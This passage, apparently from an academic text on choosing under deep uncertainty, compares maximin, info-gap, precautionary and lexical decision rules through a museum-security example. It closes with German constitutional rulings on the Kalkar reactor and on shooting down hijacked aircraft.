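which is its lowest expected utility over the set. In terms of losses, it is the method that Brown and Cox recommend against terrorists, choosing the option with the smallest maximum expected loss. If $C$ contains a single probability distribution, this is ordinary expected loss. If it contains every possible distribution, it is maximin.

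Suppose she puts the chance of a high threat between 1% and 10%, and the chance that protection is dear between 20% and 60%. The results are:

| Option | Largest expected loss, 10 million collection | Largest expected loss, 100 million collection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 101 | 1,001 |
| Graded | 42 | 222 |
| Maximal | 258 | 276 |

She would therefore choose graded protection for both collections, although under maximin, minimax regret or equal weighting she would choose the vault for the more valuable one. She needs only a justified belief that the gang is at most 10% likely, not precise estimates. For the 10 million collection, graded protection is better than the vault at every probability in her range, so she can reject the vault without being pessimistic or optimistic.

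The weakness is that somebody has to choose the range. For the 100 million collection, the vault is the better choice if the upper limit on the threat is above 13%. At 15%, the largest expected loss is 322 with graded protection and 286 with the vault. Someone who wants the vault only has to argue that 15% is possible, which is hard to disprove.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the rule describes a person's choices if her preferences meet certain conditions. Most of these are standard, such as being able to rank every option, but two are more distinctive. Uncertainty aversion means that hedging between two equally good options never makes her worse off. Certainty-independence means that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after mixing both in the same proportion with the same guaranteed outcome. If she meets these conditions and prefers at least one option to another,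 exactly one set $C$ fits her choices. But the theorem doesn't show that $C$ matches the evidence. A reviewer would want to know whether $C$ is wide because she knows little or because she dislikes uncertainty.

The rule explains a common pattern of choice that expected utility can't. Many people would rather bet on a ball from an urn that is half red and half black than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can make both colours in the second urn less than 50% likely. But if the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a pessimist gives each colour a 30% chance of winning and so prefers the first urn. The fact that many people choose this way doesn't prove that they are right to do so.

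### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor asked which reasonable requirements each of the older rules could satisfy. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the rules axiom by axiom, and Luce and Raiffa set out the results for ten axioms. Maximin, minimax regret, equal weighting and the Hurwicz rule all satisfy six of them. For example, they all rank every option, pay no attention to labels and prefer an option that does better in every state. The other four separate the rules:

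| Requirement | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same loss to every option in one state changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Splitting a state into two with identical losses changes nothing | Equal weighting |
| If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is no worse than either | Hurwicz, unless $\alpha=1$ |

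The Hurwicz rule breaks the last requirement because a coin toss averages away the good outcomes an optimist looks forward to. Luce and Raiffa find this a weak excuse, since the toss only gives the optimist one of two options she already likes equally. They imagine Hurwicz replying that he doesn't mind being pushed back to maximin, because he invented his rule only to appease people who found maximin too gloomy.

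No rule can satisfy all ten requirements. Milnor showed that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies the first two requirements in the table and the three I gave as examples, but equal weighting breaks the third requirement in the table.

The director must therefore choose which requirement to give up. Some theorists think the requirement about splitting states is essential to complete ignorance, because giving two halves of a state more weight than the whole means claiming to know something. Others find it absurd that a loss common to every option could affect the choice. Someone who suspects manipulation has a practical reason to prefer maximin to equal weighting or minimax regret, because a vault builder can't change the maximin choice by adding a decoy option or by giving six names to the same kind of ground. He can still change it by introducing a scenario with a more dangerous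 burglar, so the limit on credible scenarios matters a great deal.

Taking a vote among the rules doesn't work either, because the majority ranking can be circular. Luce and Raiffa give three options for which two of three rules rank the first above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first. Checking whether the rules give different answers is more useful. For the 10 million collection, every rule that ignores probabilities selects graded protection, except the Hurwicz rule with almost no weight on the worst case. The director can therefore recommend graded protection without settling which rule is best.

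### Asking for a result that is good enough

All these rules select the best option by some criterion. Robust satisficing instead starts with an outcome the decision-maker needs and selects the option that will still deliver it if her estimates are badly wrong. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which expresses this idea mathematically. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim 2012) explains that a decision-maker using maximin asks how bad the worst case is, while one using info-gap asks how wrong her models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap when nobody can say how large the error might be, because there is then no meaningful worst case to plan for.

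Let $L_c$ be the largest acceptable loss and $U(h)$ the set of states that differ from the best estimate by no more than $h$. The robustness of an option is

$$\hat h(a)=\max\{h\ge 0:\ \ell(a,s)\le L_c\ \text{for every } s\in U(h)\}.$$

Suppose the director knows that the ground is bad. A valuer estimates that the collection is worth 1,000 units, but it might be worth far more. The table shows the highest value the collection could have without a visit from the gang costing her more than she can accept.

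| Largest acceptable loss | Standard | Graded | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Already fails at 1,000 | 1,350 (35% above the estimate) | Fails at any value |
| 500 | Already fails at 1,000 | 2,350 (135% above) | 5,000 (400% above) |

If she can afford to lose only 300, graded protection is more robust, because the vault alone costs 400. If she can afford to lose 500, the vault is more robust, so, oddly, the museum that can bear a larger loss should buy the stronger protection. Ben-Haim considers such reversals a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what one needs.

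Ben-Haim also argues that in many important situations, though not all, the more robust option is more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In this example, the more robust option is the vault. With a limit of 500, it keeps the loss acceptable whenever graded protection does, and also when the collection is worth between 2,350 and 5,000, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are.

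The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, Ben-Haim's most persistent critic, says in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* that info-gap robustness is only maximin in disguise. We can show this by letting the decision-maker choose both the option and the size of error that she wants to survive. Give her a score of $h$ if the loss is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Her problem is then

$$\max_{a,\,h}\ \min_{s\in U(h)}\varphi(a,h,s),\qquad
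\varphi(a,h,s)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if }\ell(a,s)\le L_c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which has exactly the form of maximin. A 2008 paper by Davidovitch and Ben-Haim denied that this was possible, and Sniedovich traces their mistake to treating $h$ as a fixed number.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the two methods can still lead to different choices. If the director applies maximin to her losses and allows the collection to be worth up to 10,000, she buys the vault. If she uses info-gap with a limit of 300, she buys graded protection. Ben-Haim had acknowledged part of this in a 2007 paper with two economists at Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. They found an "observational equivalence" between the two methods but said policymakers would behave differently depending on which one they used, because policymakers often have to keep inflation or some other target within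 a given limit.

Sniedovich's other objection matters more for someone choosing how much protection to buy. Info-gap measures error outwards from an estimate, and under deep uncertainty that estimate may be nearly worthless. Ben-Haim replies that a large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range around the estimate, and that the analyst has to judge whether it is large. But she can't judge that without some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. The vault can survive an error of 400%, but if the collection is really worth ten times the valuer's figure, the gang's visit will cost 600 and exceed the director's limit. It would help the director to find out how far this valuer has been wrong before.

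## When assuming the worst is justified

None of the rules for choosing without probabilities works well everywhere, but the museum director doesn't need one that does. She needs to know whether maximin makes sense for the choice in front of her. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though he was writing about justice, not security. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would turn out rich or poor, gifted or not, and argued that they would follow maximin and pick the rules that are best for whoever ends up worst off. He didn't think maximin was a good rule in general. He defended it for situations with three features:

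- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about what she might gain above the guaranteed minimum.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that she can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core precautionary principle". He asks us to choose between an option that brings either \$100 or a bullet and one that brings either \$50 or a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea how likely the bullet is, we should take the second, because an extra \$50 matters so little by comparison. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so his principle needs a test of plausibility like those courts and regulators have tried. He thinks people already reason this way when they buy insurance, and that climate change and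 genetically modified crops meet his conditions.

Not everyone accepts that he has found the core of precaution. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that his principle matches our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and thinks the varied precautions people take in navigation match them better. Sunstein notes that the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date, as does nuclear power, to which the political theorist Jon Elster had applied maximin. The probability of a harm may be unknown at first but known twenty years later.

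### Testing the conditions on a vault

In another version of the choice between the alarm and the vault, the painting is worth 100 million. The alarm costs 1 million, and the vault costs 2 million on sound ground or 12 million on bad ground. The largest possible loss is 101 million with the alarm and 12 million with the vault, so maximin selects the vault.

The director may well lack reliable probabilities, since professional gangs are rare and can adapt to whatever she installs, but someone else may have a rough estimate. An insurer, for example, has its own money at stake. If it will cover the painting against theft for 500,000 a year, it probably thinks the yearly chance of theft is below 0.5%.

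She can also say that the alarm's worst case is unacceptable, because losing 101 million would close the museum. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable too. If the museum can raise only 8 million, a 12 million vault would also close it.

Rawls's condition that the chooser care little for gains is the hardest to meet. On sound ground, the vault costs 1 million more than the alarm, which a museum looking after a 100 million painting could reasonably ignore. On bad ground it costs 11 million more, which the museum might badly need for its roof. The director doesn't know which kind of ground she has, so she doesn't know whether choosing the vault would mean giving up something she cares about, and evidence about the gang can't help her find out. To apply the condition, people need to know roughly what protection costs, but they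 invoke the maximum-security rule precisely when nobody knows.

Defenders of precaution often assume that society could bear its cost even in the worst case. Gardiner relied on the claim that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that much higher energy prices would probably bring unemployment and poverty, which governments can't treat as trivial. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares two worst cases for climate policy, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure" and "Methane Nightmare". The choice between them is easy if wasted money is the worst that precaution can do. But precaution can also cause deaths, as it probably did when baggage screening led some passengers to drive instead of flying.

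Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the director could choose the vault even on bad ground if she gives up only money. This reading doesn't help when both options involve deaths.

Whether assuming the worst is justified may also depend on who bears the risk. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, accept that good decisions aren't always cautious, since heroes sometimes have good reasons to put gains ahead of safety. But they think caution becomes an obligation when the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it. They use an example from Petrenko and McArthur, who say that a man may play Russian roulette with his own head if he thinks it worthwhile, but not with somebody else's, however small the chance of firing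 the bullet. This is a good reason to demand more caution from a laboratory that could infect a city than from a climber who risks only himself. It also limits what the laboratory's regulator can do, because people may not have agreed to the harms that protective measures cause either.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues that no sane person could live by maximin, the rule Rawls had chosen. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One job is tedious and badly paid but close to home. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and she would have to fly there the next day. Her plane might crash, and death is worse than a tedious job, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much she wants to go. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin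 seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks the basic mistake is to let behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely disaster, no matter how unlikely it is.

Rawls's conditions exclude this example because we have good statistics on plane crashes and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi anticipated this reply. He accepted that maximin gives reasonable advice in some situations, but claimed that these are exactly the ones where maximising expected utility gives equally good advice, or nearly so. If he is right, maximin is unnecessary even where Rawls's conditions hold. In 2011, Greg Bognar argued similarly against Gardiner that someone who treats the outcomes as equally likely and maximises expected utility will make the choices Gardiner's principle recommends wherever it applies, and will also get an answer where it doesn't.

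The usual reply is that equal probabilities are a guess. Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating an unknown danger as if it were a casino game with known odds. The director saw how easily such a guess can go wrong when a geologist changed her answer by splitting sound ground into five types. She can be more confident in an answer if maximin and expected utility agree on it. When they disagree, Harsanyi's argument gives her a reason to prefer expected utility only if she has probabilities worth using.

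Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, questions whether the missing probabilities are the main issue. People might focus on the worst case because they dislike not knowing the odds, or because they think bad outcomes deserve more attention even when they know the odds. Buchak argues that the second reason is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. She also shows how to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others, which would let the traveller fly to Chicago.

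### Infinite risk aversion

Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. We can see why if the director knows that the ground is bad. The alarm then loses 1 or 101, and the vault always loses 12. Let $q$ be the chance of a professional gang, and suppose the director counts a loss of $\ell$ as $\ell^k$, so that a higher $k$ means a stronger dislike of large losses. She prefers the vault if

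$$q\cdot 101^k+(1-q)\cdot 1^k>12^k .$$

With $k=1$, she compares average losses and chooses the vault if $q$ is above 11%. With $k=2$, she chooses it if $q$ is above about 1.4%. To choose the vault when the gang has a one in a million chance of coming, she needs a $k$ of about 6.5, and for one in a billion she needs about 9.7. No finite $k$ makes her choose the vault for every $q$ above zero, but maximin does.

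Sunstein answers that this calculation starts from a known $q$. If the director has no probability to put into the formula, her choice of the vault doesn't show how risk-averse she is. He accepts that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If she knows the chance lies between 0.02% and 0.05% and would still pay any price to remove it, she is being extraordinarily cautious.

### Do we ever lack probabilities?

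Milton Friedman followed Leonard Savage in rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because we can infer one from their choices. A director who cares about average losses and refuses to pay an extra 11 million for the vault acts as though the gang is no more than 11% likely.

Sunstein replies that we could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, for example about cars and mysterious noises, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Elster imagines asking a political scientist how likely Norway is to be a democracy in 3000. The political scientist could give a figure, but nobody would think of acting on it.

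Choices don't create evidence, so Friedman hasn't shown that deep uncertainty is impossible. But the director still has to choose, and it helps her to know that turning down the vault amounts to betting that the chance is below 11%. She can then ask whether she would defend that bet to the painting's owner.

A more serious objection is that deep uncertainty is rare. Sunstein largely accepts this and concedes that Gardiner's argument might then apply only to exotic cases, but he adds that we are living with some of them, such as new technologies and the early stages of a pandemic. If someone can defend a range of probabilities, the director should use it, because ignoring it to justify using maximin would throw away information.

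### Is the qualified rule trivial?

Conditions strict enough to make maximin reasonable may limit it to cases where the right choice is already obvious, such as paying \$1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Elster's version, which recommends maximin when the options have the same best outcome, has the same weakness. A vault and an alarm rarely meet that condition, because the vault costs more even if no thief comes.

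One reply is that officials have often got the easy cases wrong. The philosopher Daniel Steel compared cases where governments acted too late with cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. Delay often caused serious and lasting harm, while many of the alleged excesses involved no regulation at all, or only a mild and easily reversed measure, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel concludes that policy is biased towards delay when an influential group gains in the short term and the harm is uncertain or distant, and that a precautionary principle can correct this bias.

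This is a good argument for acting sooner, but not for buying the strongest protection available. It also may not apply to security. After September 2001 the American government moved quickly and spent heavily, and critics such as Mueller and Stewart accuse it of doing too much.

### Sunstein's two questions

Sunstein's own proposal applies when protection requires giving something up. He suggests that someone considering maximin ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what she would lose by avoiding it. He thinks people can often answer both questions without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

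Suppose one option yields 10 or −5 and another yields 15 or −6. Maximin favors the first. That is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor annoyance and 15 is much better than 10. Similarly, if a new technology could bring \$2 billion a year in net benefits or lose \$10 million, maximin would require banning it, but a country that can easily absorb the loss might well go ahead.

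Here are the answers for the vault compared with the alarm, in millions:

| Value of painting | Ground | How much the vault cuts the largest loss | What it wastes if only amateurs come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sound | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | Bad | −1 (the vault is worse) | 11 |
| 100 | Sound | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | Bad | 89 | 11 |

The only hard case is the more valuable painting on bad ground, where the director has to decide whether cutting the largest loss by 89 million is worth a possible waste of 11 million. This judgment still depends partly on probabilities. If she compares average losses, saying yes means acting as though the gang is more than 11% likely, and if she especially fears ruin, she can say yes at a lower probability. Sunstein's questions are still useful because she can often answer them without knowing whether the true probability is 20% or 60%.

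Sunstein also warns that maximin could exhaust a budget. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It also faces an equal number of lesser but still very bad hazards with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. The society can remove any of these dangers, but removing each one is expensive. If it follows maximin, it spends heavily on the catastrophes and may have nothing left for a hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

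This happens if the society considers the catastrophes one at a time. If it considers its whole budget at once, maximin can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose ten threats could each destroy the museum, and the director can afford to remove only one. As with the bribed guard, no option prevents the worst case, so maximin favors the cheapest option, which is to spend nothing. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) mentions a similar problem with precautionary rules, which may allow each chemical in a set but forbid the whole set, even when the chemicals don't interact. A reviewer should therefore ask what else the same money could protect, because applying a rule to one threat at a time can make each purchase look necessary.

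### Peterson's charge of incoherence

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no precise precautionary rule is compatible with some modest requirements of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) restates Peterson's two main results and proves them from weaker assumptions.

One result shows a problem with a rule that compares options only by their chance of catastrophe. The rule rejects the option with the higher chance and treats options with the same chance as equally acceptable. Suppose two vault designs each have a 3% chance of catastrophe. With design A, there is a 2% chance that a gang only takes the painting and a 1% chance that it also kills a guard. With design B, the two figures are reversed. The rule treats the designs as equally acceptable, but surely a lower chance of a killing is better, other things being equal, so only A is acceptable.

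A supporter of precaution can avoid this result by dropping the part about ties, as Stewart acknowledges. The other result is harder to avoid. It concerns a rule that rejects an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, provided that neither chance is negligible and the two catastrophes are comparable. Peterson showed that this rule conflicts with letting better ordinary outcomes make up for some extra chance of catastrophe. In Stewart's version, the conflict arises if even one such trade-off is acceptable.

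A patient in severe pain may have to choose between an operation with a 2% risk of death and a drug with a 1% risk. If she may reasonably choose the operation because it would end the pain, and 2% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, then the rule is wrong to forbid her choice. Stewart's proof takes only a few lines because one assumption forbids all such choices and the other permits at least one. The result shows that a person who refuses every trade-off can't also accept the operation, but it doesn't show that refusing every trade-off is self-contradictory.

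Some critics reply that Peterson's assumptions don't fit the cases that precaution is meant for. Alan Randall objects that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least a comparison of their likelihoods. Thomas Boyer-Kassem argues that fatal and non-fatal outcomes may not be comparable in value. Stewart's version avoids much of this criticism because it needs no complete ranking and allows many pairs of events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. But it still needs some cases where one option is clearly more likely than another to be fatal, so it gives little guidance when nobody can make even that comparison.

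### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches accept that precaution rules out some trade-offs, and build a consistent theory around this. As Stefánsson explains, their model gives each outcome two scores. The first, $u_1$, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, $u_2$, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Option B is better than option A if

$$EU_1(B)>EU_1(A),\quad\text{or}\quad EU_1(B)=EU_1(A)\ \text{ and }\ EU_2(B)>EU_2(A),$$

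where $EU$ is the expected value of the score. Since $EU_1$ is just the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign, the rule is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible and to consider everything else only when there is a tie. Mathematicians call such a ranking lexical, because a dictionary also looks at the second letter only when the first letters match.

The model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility except continuity, which Harsanyi said maximin violates. It therefore avoids Peterson's contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. If a vault cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, the director must buy it whatever it costs, unless the cost could be catastrophic too.

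Suppose graded protection leaves a 3% chance that thieves ruin the museum. A vault would cut this to 1%, but there is a 5% chance that its builders hit bad ground and the extra cost ruins the museum. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of ruin with the vault is about 6%, so a director following the lexical rule would choose graded protection. The rule can support maximum protection only if the director has also counted the risks that the protection itself creates.

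Stefánsson argues that the model has a worse problem when catastrophe is a matter of degree. Suppose a government thinks that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most $x-1$ extra patients in intensive care, and decides that the economic gain is worth it. Then a little-trusted expert predicts $x$ extra patients, the number the government has defined as catastrophic. Because he might be right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though his prediction is only one patient higher. Making the threshold vague doesn't help, because the government may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or have no permissible option. Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, are all or nothing and so avoid this version of the problem.

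Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly as a practical approximation for urgent decisions where nobody can calculate expected utilities. Stefánsson agrees that it might work better in practice than a futile attempt at precision. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) extend the model to several possible catastrophes, so it can also guide how to divide a budget. When the catastrophes are equally bad, the aim is to minimise the expected number of them. For the director with ten threats and money to remove one, this is a better guide than maximin, though she now needs some idea of which threat is most likely. A hazard just short of catastrophic still gets money only when spending it elsewhere wouldn't reduce the risk of any catastrophe.

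Stewart suggests reversing the order. The director first keeps only the options that are best at some probability within her range. From these, she chooses the one with the best worst-case expected result. For her 10 million collection, the first step removes the most expensive vault, because graded protection was better at every probability she considered possible. She then uses precaution only to choose among the options that expected utility leaves open, so it can't force her to buy something that no reasonable estimate supports.

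### Proportion and the safe minimum standard

Other writers limit how much protection the rule can require. Steel requires a precaution to be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat. He also rejects a precaution if the reasoning behind it counts equally against it, as when a vault meant to save the museum might bankrupt the museum. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the cheapest, whereas maximum security requires the strongest available.

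The "Gambler's Principle" is much stricter, but it applies only to the very worst harms. The Markkula Center's *The Principles of Prevention, Precaution, Prudent Vigilance, Polluter Pays, Gambler's, and Proaction* traces it to Jonas and to Michael Davis, who phrased it as "don't bet more than you can afford to lose". If no plausible benefit would persuade us to accept a harm, we should refuse any design that risks it, however small the chance. Davis adds "all else equal", which matters because a person can't follow this advice if every option carries some chance of an unacceptable harm.

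The most useful comparison comes from conservation. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for living resources, which requires keeping only enough of a species or habitat to avoid losing it irreversibly. Richard Bishop later added the exception that made the standard well known: society should meet it unless the social cost is unacceptably large.

Economists first defended the standard with maximin, but Ready and Bishop showed in 1991 that the argument depends on what people don't know. Suppose a disease would cost 100, and saving a rare plant costs 10. If we know that the plant contains a cure but not whether the disease will come, saving the plant costs at most 10 and letting it die out could cost 100, so maximin favors saving it. If we know that the disease will come but not whether the plant contains a cure, saving the plant could leave us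 with a total cost of 110, while letting it die out costs 100, so maximin favors letting it die out.

Security planners face the same problem when they don't know whether a measure will work. If a gang is certain to come and the vault might fail, a director who follows maximin would reject the vault as a waste of money, even though a small chance of saving a painting worth 100 million could be well worth the price. The safe minimum standard avoids this result because it starts from a presumption in favour of protection instead of comparing worst cases.

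| Version | What it asks for | When cost can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's core principle | The least bad worst case, if his conditions hold | When people care about what they would give up |
| Gambler's Principle | No bet that risks an unacceptable harm | Never, unless other things aren't equal |
| Lexical utility | The lowest chance of catastrophe | Only in a tie, or if the cost is itself catastrophic |
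| Steel's proportionality | The cheapest adequate measure | Whenever something cheaper is adequate |
| Safe minimum standard | Enough protection to prevent an irreversible loss | When the social cost is unacceptably large |

### Does a cost ceiling rescue the rule?

With a ceiling, the maximum-security rule would be to buy the strongest protection that costs no more than some amount $K$, so the museum would not have to spend everything it has. But the choice of protection then depends mostly on $K$, and someone has to explain how $K$ is set.

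If the spending ceiling $K$ depends on how likely and how large the harm is, the director is back to comparing costs with benefits. To avoid that comparison, the director can set $K$ by what the museum can't afford to give up, such as the money that pays for its fire doors. As long as the spending stays below $K$, the rule still lets the museum protect the painting without proof that the gang is likely, and anyone who thinks the protection is too expensive has to show why. But the director has no reason to spend up to the ceiling if an alarm and two guards would protect the painting nearly as well as the vault.

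So a ceiling replaces the maximum-security rule with a more modest presumption in favour of adequate protection. This is easier to defend because nobody has to ignore the cost.

American law on endangered species went through a similar change. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter, because it read the law as putting species first whatever the cost. Congress then created a committee that could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee refused to exempt the dam because it concluded that the dam wasn't worth finishing even on economic grounds. Congress exempted it anyway later that year, which shows how much an exception for unacceptable costs depends on the judgment of the people who apply it.

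A ceiling is also hard to apply when nobody knows the cost. The obvious remedy is to find out first, but a director who follows maximin strictly may refuse to, even when the answer would tell her what to do. Suppose a survey of the ground costs 100,000, and the painting is worth 10 million. If the ground is sound, she builds the vault and loses 2.1 million in all. If it is bad, she buys the alarm and could lose 11.1 million. Under maximin, she rejects the survey, because without it she would buy the alarm and lose 11 million at most. Most people would gladly pay 100,000 for a chance to cut the largest loss by almost 9 million.

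### A test for a proposed use of the rule

Someone who wants to assume the worst, or has to judge a colleague who does, can take these steps in order:

1. Write down the worst realistic outcome of every option, including the strongest protection. Include a ruinous bill, a measure that fails and harm to bystanders. If full protection has a worst case as bad as the others, its supporters can't use maximin to justify it.
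2. Ask whether anyone can defend even a rough upper limit on the probability. If so, use it to compare expected losses, and keep maximin for cases where the limit would be pure invention.
3. Find out whether a cheap test or a short delay would reveal the cost or the threat. If it would, and temporary protection is good enough in the meantime, get the information before committing.
4. Compare the strongest protection with the next strongest, not with doing nothing. Using the highest realistic cost, work out how much the upgrade cuts the largest loss and what it wastes if the threat never comes. It passes easily if it prevents a loss that nobody could accept and the waste is something that nobody would much miss.
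5. If the waste would matter, work out the break-even probability of the upgrade and ask its supporters whether they would act on that figure. They may reasonably accept a lower probability to avoid ruin, but they should say how much lower.
6. List the other threats that could do as much damage, and apply the same reasoning to each. If the money would run out before the end of the list, divide it according to how much danger each purchase removes.

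## Weighing security against rights and open research

Suppose the museum director decides that a bribed guard is the worst credible threat, and that the strongest protection is software that reads the guards' private messages. She can easily enter the software's cost, 20,000 a year, in a loss table. She could enter 50,000 for the guards' privacy, but she would be making that figure up. Any figure would also imply that she may read the messages if the painting is valuable enough, and a guard who thinks she has no right to read them would reject that.

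Loss tables also add up burdens without showing who carries them. Suppose the museum questions 600 visitors for 20 minutes each, or questions five cleaners for 40 hours each because they were born in the same country as a gang of thieves. Both come to 200 hours. Most people would find the treatment of the cleaners far worse, because the cleaners never agreed to it and the museum picked them out by birthplace.

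Open research is hard to include in a decision table because it can reveal dangers the table doesn't list, and nobody can say in advance what the next discovery will be worth. A museum director can list only the dangers someone has thought of, and outsiders often find the others. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, mention the computer scientist Matt Blaze, who published weaknesses in physical locks and met people with very different views on whether that was right. Knowing about those weaknesses could help a museum that uses the locks, but it could also help a burglar.

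### A weight, a constraint or a demand for proportionality

If the director treats privacy as a weight, she adds the loss of privacy to the other losses and picks the option with the best total. If she treats it as a constraint, she rules out every option that violates it before comparing the rest. If she requires proportionality, she may intrude on privacy only if the measure passes several tests. In German constitutional law, the measure must serve a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, and be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work equally well. The intrusion must also not be out of proportion to what it protects.

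When a right is only one consideration to be weighed against security, the maximum-security rule nearly always overrides it, because assuming the worst makes the potential loss from weaker security as large as anyone can credibly claim. Treating the right as a constraint prevents this. The rule then requires the strongest protection that violates nobody's rights, which may be a good deal weaker than the strongest on the market.

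The strongest measure can easily pass the necessity test of proportionality, because usually nothing milder works as well. The final test is harder for supporters of the rule, who have to say how much safety the guards' loss of privacy would add. They can't do that without some evidence about the danger, which they usually lack.

People who disagree about a security measure often don't notice that some of them are weighing benefits and harms while others are upholding a right. Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can fix it. They stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw. If the researchers announce it, some patients may have the implant removed out of needless fear and lose its benefits. Someone who weighs benefits and harms would therefore keep quiet, while someone who thinks patients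 have a right to know what is in their bodies would tell them. More evidence about attackers wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both already accept that no one will exploit the flaw.

### The reactor at Kalkar

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to endorsing maximum protection in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities had granted a first permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A court in that state thought parliament should have set more definite rules for something so dangerous and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

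The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges compared this with two looser standards. Under "generally recognized technical rules", a regulator can follow the majority of practising engineers, but their opinion lags behind new technology. The "state of the art" standard is stricter because it doesn't depend on general acceptance. The Act's standard was stricter than both because it also referred to scientific knowledge. If scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers couldn't yet build it, the authorities had to refuse the licence, so in such cases the Act required more than the strongest protection available.

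The Federal Constitutional Court called this the principle of the best possible protection. It read the Act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, with a stricter limit the more serious the possible harm. The judges gave no formula, but if a regulator kept the average loss constant, an accident ten times as bad would have to be ten times as rare.

The judges did not require the probability of an accident to be zero. Nobody can rule out every future accident with certainty, and a state that insisted on it would have to ban nearly every technology that needs a licence. Once the authorities had excluded accidents as far as practical reason allows, all citizens had to bear the residual risk. The Act let the executive decide how much risk that was. The judges approved because officials can adjust safety measures as knowledge changes, whereas rigid rules would hold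 safety back.

The judges also refused to predict whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful. They considered this a political question, which parliament would have to revisit if new dangers emerged. Construction finished in 1985, but the reactor never went into operation.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man took control of a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest. Partly in response, the German parliament passed a law in January 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop him. Six people challenged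 the law on the ground that they often flew.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void for two reasons. The first was the division of powers, since the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to deal with a disaster. The Court relaxed this limit in 2012 for exceptional catastrophes. The second was human dignity, because a state that shoots down the aircraft kills the passengers as a means of saving other people and so treats them as objects. The 2012 decision left this reason in place. According to the legal scholar Lepsius, the Court answered "definitely not" to the question of whether security concerns may override the lives of individuals.

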